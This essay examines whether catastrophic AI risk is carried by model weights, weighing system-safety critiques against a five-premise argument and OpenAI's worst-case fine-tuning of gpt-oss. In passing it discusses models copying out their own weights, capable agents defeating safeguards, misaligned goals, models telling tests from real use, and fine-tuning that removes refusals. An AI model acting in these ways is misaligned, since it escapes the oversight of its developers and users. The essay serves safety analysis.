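# The case that catastrophic AI risk is carried by model weights

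## Model weights, deployed systems and the claim in dispute

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Together with the network's architecture, the fixed set of calculations that uses them, they determine how an AI model responds to any input. Researchers and policy writers disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI lies in the weights. Critics of AI alignment research, drawing on safety engineering and the social study of technology, argue that harm and safety arise from people, institutions and machines acting together, so a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Their opponents largely accept this for everyday harms but not for catastrophes, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. They argue that a model's dangerous abilities, and perhaps its aims, are stored in the weights and remain there wherever the weights are copied or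 moved, and that a capable enough model could defeat any safeguards people put around it.

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a passage, checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually followed, and turns the error into a single number, the loss: for one prediction, the negative logarithm of that probability. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss averaged over a batch of text and η for a small step size, one update in its simplest form is

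θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and the program repeats such updates until it has worked through trillions of tokens. Nobody writes any particular ability into the result. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, developers discover what such a model can do after training, where traditional engineers define it beforehand.

This stage, pre-training, yields a network that continues text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using worked examples of good answers and people's rankings of answers; the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, illustrates this with the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which builds an engineer's instruction to slow down into concrete and keeps working after the engineer leaves. The judgments of the people who wrote the data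 and ranked the answers persist in the weights in much the same way, though training transforms them and sometimes produces behaviour that none of those people anticipated. Whoever holds the weights can also train them further, which is called fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the original cost.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To get an answer from them, someone also needs code for the architecture, chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and a program that feeds text in and reads text out. The forum essay *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* describes how systems are built up in layers, starting with a "trivial system" that takes one prompt and returns one token. Feeding each new token back in until some stopping point produces the passage of text that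 a single call to a commercial service returns. A developer can then add a chat window, connect the program to the internet, or run it in a loop in which the model plans, acts through software tools and reads the results. People call a system with such a loop an agent. More tools and better prompts can improve an agent, as can a better model.

The deployed system is the model together with its software, tools, computing power, filters, users and operators. Even careful writers use the word "model" for different layers. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that one of its models lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers had no description showing whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its surrounding code, long-term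 memory, tools and guardrails.

### Protections inside the weights and outside them

Developers work on safety in both the weights and the deployed system. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists four steps: pre-training, post-training, evaluation before release and monitoring after it. The company shapes the weights by leaving some material out of the training data and by training the model to refuse some requests. Monitoring happens on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes both kinds of protection against a single harm. OpenAI trains its models not to generate child sexual abuse material. It also watches how people use the service, runs other models to detect abuse, and uses hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known images.

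Input and output filters, account checks and usage monitoring are service-level safeguards. A copy of the weights includes the trained refusals but not these safeguards, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to build new ones.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tried to measure how much safety the outer layer adds. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, its auditors attacked both the consumer product and the underlying model, and attributed the difference in results to the product's safeguards. Of 420 attacks, each spread over several messages, 145 produced the harmful content in full, though that pooled figure mixes systems that nearly always refuse with others that do much worse. Even the underlying model in such a test runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor traffic and cut off an account, but the developer can do neither to someone who has the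 model file. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay critical of early proposals to regulate frontier models, argues that anyone with the full model has far more power than someone who can only reach it through a restricted service.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

The sociotechnical critique starts from system safety engineering, a discipline much older than language models. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard statement of its position in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She writes that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014), and that engineers must control it at the system level. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she also wants investigators to look beyond blame and include social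 and organisational structures among the causes they study.

Accidents in which every part did what its makers specified support this point. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes several. According to the paper, investigators at Chernobyl found no specific failed component and no operator who had departed from procedure; the engineering culture had let staff run the reactor in ways its designers never intended. The Boeing 737 MAX is more relevant here because one component was used in two systems. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and offered this as sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in the airliner in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. The paper's AI example is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using past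 healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had been explicitly worried about bias.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "AI system" to include data pipelines, user interfaces, approval processes, procurement, incentives and political-economic forces. Benchmark scores for alignment or robustness describe only one component of that system. The researchers write that good scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety.

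Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same reasoning to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey by 96 experts. The survey defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user and the operator. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this describes reliability rather than safety. A facial recognition system can be perfectly reliable and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather models in aviation are often wrong without much danger, because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. So reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and AI models "cannot be safe in isolation".

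Research on fairness had reached a similar point some years before. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named five mistakes that result from computer scientists' habit of abstracting a module from its surroundings to reason about it: the framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps. They traced all five to a failure to consider how social context is interlaced with technology.

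Few engineers would now dispute that the harm an AI model can do depends partly on the system and setting in which it is used. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at the US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same act can be a nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The textbook chapter *Safety* advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it.

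The accident record supports the claim that no test of a model alone can show that the systems containing it are safe. Something about the model could still make those systems dangerous. Dobbe seems to accept this in an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, which calls frontier models "unsafe-by-design". If calling a model safe is meaningless without a context, calling it unsafe should be too, unless some components are hazardous in nearly every context. Systems safety allows for such components. Kroll and colleagues report that its gold standard is redesign that removes a hazard altogether, which it prefers to adding controls. That preference would favour changing a model that has dangerous tendencies, though Kroll and colleagues do not draw this conclusion and count alignment among the requirements on component performance.

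### Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse

The best-known application of this outlook to language models is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question about a model without first specifying where and how people will use it. In their view, the opposite assumption, that safety is something a model has or lacks, pervades the field but is hardly ever stated. Companies rely on it when they spend heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. So do campaigners who want restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and regulators who look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes risky.

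Their leading example is phishing, which means sending deceptive emails to get people to open a malicious link or attachment. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But a phishing email reads like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. To ensure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including marketing emails.

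The general argument is that whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and what happens to the answer afterwards. The person asking controls which of these facts reach the model. An adversary will withhold the incriminating ones, so even a perfectly aligned model lacks the information it needs to tell good requests from bad. This problem is more fundamental than jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but that would not stop the phishing request, which does not need to get around the model's trained refusals.

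They apply the argument to two more cases. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading items on social media had fifty times the effect of false ones. A model that refused to state falsehoods would still be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame separately. Would-be bioterrorists can already find information about pathogens online. Their hard problems are getting materials, keeping cell cultures alive without catching the disease, and dispersing the pathogen. Most of the questions they might ask a model along the way concern synthetic biology in general, so the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped them.

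The biological example is weaker than the phishing one. The phishing example depends only on the attacker's control over context, which holds for a model of any ability. The claim about pathogens also depends on a model adding little to what a search engine and a library provide. That was a judgment about the models of 2024, and it may stop being true as capabilities grow.

If models cannot tell good uses from bad, defences belong mainly outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending the places that attacks target, with tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also see an advantage in closed services, because operators can review hundreds of queries from one account, sometimes after seeing the finished attack, which is far easier than judging each query as it arrives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) later proposed supplying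 some of the context models lack by allowing only verified users to receive answers that have both harmless and harmful uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, and focusing red teaming on what attackers could newly accomplish. They would have third parties do this red teaming, since a developer would rather not learn that its own model can be used to build an effective hacking pipeline.

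Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay's argument in ways that people who cite its title tend to omit. They do not call aligning models useless. They say some outputs are bad however they are used, naming sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, and they consider it important to train models to refuse to produce the former. They first listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted consented. They also find it sensible to study models directly where people rely too much on flawed answers, as with questions about elections. Most importantly, the essay is "primarily about misuse". They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking (where a model games the measure that scores it), and they do not analyse these fully.

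### Replies to the essay

Readers criticized the essay for what it leaves out. One, commenting at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published it, asked about a model that does something malicious without any request from its user. The reader suggested that whether a model would do this looks like a property of the model, and one the user would want to know about. Another objected that the essay conflates two claims: that good model properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that model properties cannot pose a safety problem. The phishing example supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second. The same reader added that if a very capable model might be both power-seeking and good at hiding it, tools for inspecting the model are among the few useful things to invest in.

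Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, published a milder reply in May 2024, titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe finds important points in the essay along with some incorrect ones, and argues that some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model while others belong to the system or the context of deployment. In O'Keefe's view, choosing the best place to intervene takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either level do not help. O'Keefe's summary on the post's listing is that people can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model. That claim is hard to deny, but it makes the model only one useful place to intervene among several, and the case for weights requires that intervening there be essential.

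Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously still doubt that alignment is a property of models. *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* calls an "aligned model" a type error, the programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object. On this view, agents and systems have aims, while a model is a function that someone evaluates. RLHF may keep a chatbot polite but leave open what an agent built from the same model will do. In a related forum debate about whether anyone can call a system safe without a standard to test it against, one participant concluded more generally that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them, setting aside "exotic" worries about inner optimizers.

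An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, possibly not the one that training rewarded. The type-error essay makes an exception for the possibility that such a process might develop if models and training runs grow large enough. Even a single output from the trivial system could then be dangerous, and the process might "break out" during training. The essay predicts that less exotic failures will come first. The exception is still a significant concession, because it places the danger in the model itself, before anyone builds an application. People who worry about misaligned goals are worried about this condition or something near it. Calling it exotic is a judgment about how likely it is, and that judgment may become outdated.

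### The argument in five premises

The case for weights as the carrier of catastrophic risk runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capability is in the weights. A capability is what a model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to do so.
2. Misaligned goals can be in the weights too. Training can leave a model with a lasting tendency to pursue outcomes that its developers and users did not intend.
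3. Weights can leave their safeguards. A developer may release them, a thief may take them, or the model may copy them out by its own action.
4. A capable enough agent could defeat the safeguards that remain.
5. In those cases no other protection can be relied on.

Therefore model-level alignment, which means shaping the weights themselves so that the model's tendencies are acceptable without outside restraint, is necessary for avoiding catastrophe.

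Premises 1 and 2 depend heavily on the meaning of "in". They are defensible if it means that having the weights determines who has a dangerous system, but false if it means that the file alone is enough to cause harm, since a file on a drive harms nobody. Many people can obtain chips, tool software and prompting skill, but not a frontier model's weights. If two groups have the same equipment and skill and only one has the weights, only that group has the dangerous system. How far the defensible reading holds depends on how cheap and common the other ingredients are.

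The word "necessary" also applies only if someone builds models with the relevant capability. The argument gives no reason against preferring that nobody build them.

Two scenarios can satisfy the premises, but they do not support the conclusion equally. In the first, the danger comes from the model's own goals, and alignment removes it. In the second, a person with bad intentions holds the weights, and the model's good tendencies protect people only as long as that person cannot train them away. In that case, keeping the weights from such people might matter more than aligning the model.

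### Which premises the critics address

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that dangerous capability is in the weights, at least for biology, where they argue that the hard part of an attack is in laboratories and supply chains. Kroll and colleagues argue that when a complex and poorly understood system does something unexpected, this is a kind of surprise that engineers know from older software and hardware, "not evidence of inherently new capabilities". That is a fair warning against reading too much into odd behaviour, but it does not apply to a capability that testers set out to measure and found.

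The critics have much less to offer on misaligned goals. Narayanan and Kapoor largely exclude the subject. Dobbe mentions loss of control as one of several malfunctions that developers can foresee and should take responsibility for. Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical inventions, because they think such talk draws attention away from how risk arises in real systems. That is an argument about where to direct attention, and a model could have a misaligned goal whether or not anyone focuses on it.

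Singhal is the exception and directly addresses the fear of a model "going rogue". On this account, a model is rogue to the extent that its behaviour departs from a line people drew, so the same behaviour may be rogue under one company's policy and permitted under another's. People also supply much of what pushes a model across that line, since it stays idle until somebody gives it a prompt, a set of tools or a goal. Blame should therefore fall on the people whose judgment the model carries. This is a persuasive account of responsibility, but it concedes the causal point that premise 2 needs, because Singhal allows that a model may be a causal actor, even an autonomous one, without being the sole author of its acts. Singhal also gives a reason to worry about weights in particular. Important decisions in most institutions pass through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. A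 model puts much of that judgment into one set of weights, so a systematic flaw reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream stops it, a problem reliability engineers call common-mode failure.

Apart from Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks on open and closed release, these works barely address the fact that weights can be separated from their safeguards. The gap follows from the method, in which analysts draw a boundary around an organisation and its equipment and ask how that whole might fail. Kroll and colleagues explain that a safety claim covers all the states of system and environment that the analysts foresee. Once strangers can run a component on their own machines, no list of those states is complete and no organisation can impose the controls. Critics could correctly reply that the system to analyse is then the wider society, but that analysis would have to take the component's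 own properties as given.

None of them examines whether a capable agent could defeat the safeguards around it; Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the control of highly capable AI only in later work. Systems safety traditionally assumes that the people running a system are acting in good faith, and Kroll and colleagues repeat the assumption. Singhal notes that engineers often assign accidents to safety and adversaries to security. Neither field clearly covers a component that works against its own controls, and neither Chernobyl nor the 737 MAX involved anything like one.

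The critics are most convincing when they dispute the claim that no other protection can be relied on. An email scanner works regardless of who ran the model that wrote the email, so the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keep working after the weights have left the developer's hands. Their examples do not show whether comparable defences exist against a pathogen, or against an agent that adapts to the defence. Dobbe proposes a more radical alternative, which is to avoid general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings and build simpler models that engineers can analyse. That would avoid the need for alignment where people complied, but it would do nothing about a copy of a general-purpose model held by someone who did not. Singhal, whose critique is the most recent of these, accepts that model-level safeguards are necessary and disputes only that they are sufficient,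 leaving open how well they work.

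## Whether dangerous capability is a property of the weights

The case that model weights carry catastrophic risk starts from the premise that dangerous capability is in the weights. A file on a drive does nothing by itself, so the premise has to be about what the weights would do if someone ran them in certain ways. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. For example, sugar in a jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, even though none of it is dissolving now.

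### What it is for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They identify the model with its architecture and weights. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing each next token, the prompt, the filters, and the tools. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, which they adopt because evaluators vary prompts and tools while holding the weights fixed. The same reasoning could move the boundary. If people chained a model's calls together in sufficiently complex software, they would treat the result as a new model.

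Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck. He might fail in poor lighting even if he has the skill, and a perfect score would mean little if he had memorised which vases were which. Language models' test scores are hard to interpret for the same reasons. A program that picks every token at random will occasionally produce a correct answer, and changing the prompt can considerably raise or lower a real model's scores. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

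According to Harding and Sharadin, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. In their behavioural test for this, the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and only then. A model told to answer 57 to everything gives the right sum of 23 and 34, but it fails the test because it also gives 57 for 24 and 34. Trying in this sense requires no will or intention. A refusal is no evidence of inability, because a model that refuses a question has not tried to answer it.

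For questions of risk the definition also needs a price. Let W be a set of weights, and let E(b) be all the ways of eliciting performance from them that someone with budget b could carry out. Elicitation means drawing out a capability by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The best success rate within that budget is

C(W, b) = max P(success | W, e), taken over every e in E(b)

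and the model has the capability, for a person with that budget, if C reaches some threshold δ. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold in much the same way, to separate tasks that a model solves reliably within a computing budget from lucky guesses. Where the threshold should lie depends on the harm. Someone attacking a copy of a program on a private machine can try hundreds of times and see at once which attempt worked. Someone growing a pathogen gets slow and ambiguous feedback, so an adviser who is usually wrong is of little use.

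Without the budget, the definition would be trivial, because engineers could teach a large network almost anything with unlimited further training, and a long enough prompt could contain the answer. "Affordable" therefore has to mean that eliciting the capability costs far less than building it from nothing. Counting further training as elicitation stretches Harding and Sharadin's account, since a fine-tuned model has different weights and so, strictly speaking, is a different model. But an attacker who has the weights can train them further, and whether the result counts as the same model makes no difference to the attacker.

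When the concern is harm, memorisation still matters, because a model that has memorised a working attack on a common program can help someone attack that program. The model's score misleads evaluators only if they treat it as evidence of what the model would do with a program it has never seen.

### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Philosophers call a disposition such as sugar's solubility intrinsic, because sugar keeps it wherever it is taken. They call a key's power to open a particular door extrinsic, because changing the lock can remove that power without altering the key.

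Models have both intrinsic and extrinsic capabilities. How often a model finds a flaw in a given piece of code, with a fixed prompt and fixed tools, is intrinsic, and exact copies of the weights share it. The ability to break into a particular hospital's network is extrinsic, since the hospital could end it by installing an update, without any change to the model. Harding and Sharadin draw a related distinction between what a model can do and what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might create malware using a model that could not create malware by itself.

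That distinction affects the biological case in particular. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines "High" biological capability by whether a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. Whether a model meets that definition depends on the novice, the laboratory and the information already publicly available, as well as on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the hard part of bioterrorism is the laboratory work is therefore about an extrinsic capability. It could be true even though the weights determine how well a model answers a novice's questions.

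The budget also makes capability depend on conditions outside the weights, because E(b) depends on chip prices and published techniques. But E(b) is the same for any two people with the same money and skill at the same time, so a difference in what they can get a model to do must come from the weights they hold.

### The two-way comparison

An experimenter can locate the source of an effect by changing the weights while keeping the system fixed, then changing the system while keeping the weights fixed. Tests that run many models in identical agent software, as tests of self-replication often do, make only the first comparison. The invented figures below, which give the share of attacks that succeed, show why both comparisons matter.

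| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 1% |
| Strong model | 5% | 40% |

Removing the safeguards makes no difference to the weak model but adds 35 percentage points for the strong one. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 4 points if the safeguards are in place and 39 if they are not. Statisticians call the difference between those two effects the interaction:

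(40 − 1) − (5 − 1) = 35 percentage points

Most of the danger in this table arises only when the strong model runs without safeguards, so the share attributed to each factor depends on which changes first. Suppose a company starts with the weak, protected model and ends with the strong, unprotected one, so that attack success rises from 1% to 40%. The upgrade seems to account for 4 of the 39 added points if it happens before the company drops the safeguards, and for all 39 if it happens after.

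Whether the table supports a critic of alignment research or a defender of the case for weights depends on who controls the system. The critic can point to the strong model's row, where safeguards make nearly all the difference, and the defender can point to the right-hand column, where the model does. A developer running the strong model as a service can hold the rate at 5%. Someone who has the model's weights can run it without safeguards and get 40%, while the owner of the weak model cannot get more than 1% with any setting. C measures these best available results, 40% and 1%.

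The same comparison can show when elicitation supplies the answer. If a weaker model does equally well with the same prompt, tools or training examples, the capability came from that help rather than from the stronger model's weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Before the release, the company's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates don't measure what attackers could do by retraining the model.

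The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which runs the model on tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero.

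For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web as it reasoned and gave it public and in-house collections of biology questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a command-line terminal and a web browser, but blocked sites that carried the solutions.

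The researchers compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In Wallace and colleagues' own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and scored below it on the rest. OpenAI also compared the models with scientists who have doctorates. On tacit knowledge, every model tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have earned. No model reached the median expert's 42% on questions about errors in published protocols, or the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% on new problems built from protocols that scientists had used themselves and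 that were not available online. The non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests, in which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

A model's refusal to answer is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. On long-form questions about making biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

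Cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and the model remained three percentage points below o3. On five simulated computer networks that tested attacks from start to finish, every model scored zero without help. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, making errors in tool calls and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on security puzzles didn't fix these problems, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent.

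OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either field. The researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models but would not significantly advance it. This judgment contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. So outsiders can check that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how far below High either model was.

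The comparison is also incomplete, because Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning on the Chinese models. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the claim that its release added little, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss's absolute level of capability was safe. The researchers also list reasons why a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, including larger datasets, better agent software and further pre-training on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

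With those reservations, the study is good evidence for the premise that capability is in the weights. A leading developer spent heavily on elicitation, using its best methods, and the resulting model still did not overtake a stronger one the company had. The starting weights seem to have limited how much elicitation could improve the model.

The reassuring part of the conclusion has held up poorly. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by similar intervals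 in biology, which neither estimate measures directly, they passed that level well before the end of 2026. Wallace and colleagues had foreseen that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open models past a dangerous level even if every developer correctly reported a small marginal risk.

### Latent capability

A developer who tests a model at release learns what it can do with the elicitation methods available then. The weights stay the same afterwards, but E(b) grows as people publish new techniques and computing gets cheaper. Because C is a maximum over E(b), it cannot fall for any fixed task as E(b) grows. A latent capability is one the weights can support but nobody yet knows how to draw out at a reasonable price.

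The clearest demonstration concerns mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released with open weights in September 2024, was an ordinary chat model, without the special training that makes a "reasoning model" work through a problem at length before answering. A few months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned it on just 1,000 questions, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality, each paired with a written chain of reasoning. They also found that they could make the model work longer by adding the word "Wait" to its text when it was about to stop. It would then continue, often correcting an earlier mistake.

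On competition mathematics, the fine-tuned model outperformed o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27%. Adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, from 50% to 57%. That is only two more problems out of thirty, so the effect of fine-tuning is the more important finding. Anyone who had tested the original model with ordinary prompts in 2024 would have underestimated what its weights could do after a small amount of further training.

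*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that reasoning capability is latent in pre-trained weights. This is the natural reading, because a thousand examples added to the trillions of tokens in pre-training could hardly have taught the model mathematics. An untrained network would have learned almost nothing from the same examples.

However, the reasoning in those examples came from a stronger model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues began with text generated by Google's Gemini, then switched to DeepSeek-R1 and used the revised recipe on Qwen models of several sizes. Cheap elicitation therefore depended on someone else having already built a better model. The base models also all belong to one family, so it is unclear how much of the result came from Alibaba's earlier training.

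A missing capability is not necessarily latent. Wallace and colleagues built a dataset specifically to improve gpt-oss at debugging laboratory protocols, but the model still fell short of the experts. Latent capability may be unusually easy to draw out in competition mathematics, where a model can improve by working longer and more carefully with knowledge it already has. A virologist's practical know-how, however, may never have entered the training data. Evaluators cannot tell from a failed test alone whether a capability is latent or absent. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which may also cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities.

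A company that keeps its weights private can repeat its tests when a new technique appears and restrict access if the results are bad. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights openly has to account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Tools, agent software and computation at run time

Sceptics can fairly object that capability is moving out of the weights and into tools, agent software and the computation used while a model runs. The "Wait" trick, a small example of this trend, improved a model's answers without changing any weights. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including refining models for specific tasks and letting them use more computing power to produce an answer. Only the second of these supports the objection, because refinement usually involves more training, which changes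 the weights. Bengio and colleagues also report that spending more on initial training still improves models.

OpenAI published scores for its two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so the results can be compared both by model and by effort. At higher effort, a model writes out longer reasoning before it answers. The tests are AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (a broad set of very hard expert questions). Scores are percentages.

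| Test | Model | Low effort | High effort | High effort with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 120b | 56.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 20b | 42.1 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 120b | 67.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 20b | 56.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 120b | 5.2 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20b | 4.2 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

The contest mathematics results strongly support the objection. Moving from low to high effort added 39.5 points for the larger model and 50 for the smaller. Replacing the smaller model with the larger added 14.2 points at low effort but only 3.7 at high effort, where both were approaching a perfect score. The difference was smaller on the science questions, where higher effort added 13 to 15 points and the larger model added about 9 to 10.

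Tools helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the smaller model with tools outscored the larger one without them. At low reasoning effort, they also raised the larger model's AIME score from 56.3% to 75.4%. Agent software made less difference in these studies. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next actions and pick the best, which improved its score on hacking challenges by no more than four percentage points. However, they used simple software, and they cite other groups that got better results by delegating subtasks to additional agents.

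These figures still understate how much the weights contribute. OpenAI trained both models, by similar methods, to reason at three levels of effort and to use tools. The effort setting works because that training put the skill of extended reasoning into the weights, and the table includes no model without that skill. Qwen2.5 needed fine-tuning before longer reasoning gave it results of this kind.

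Extra computation also helps much less on some of the tasks that matter for catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer the tacit-knowledge questions independently and took the most popular answer, but this brought no improvement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of 14 reasoning models. Repeated attempts are more promising in hacking, where success is easy to recognise. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

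One result from the same study supports the objection in biology, the field where it matters most. The researchers attribute most of their biology model's improvement to removing refusals and giving it a browsing tool. If they had tested only the weights, without a browser, they would have underestimated the danger.

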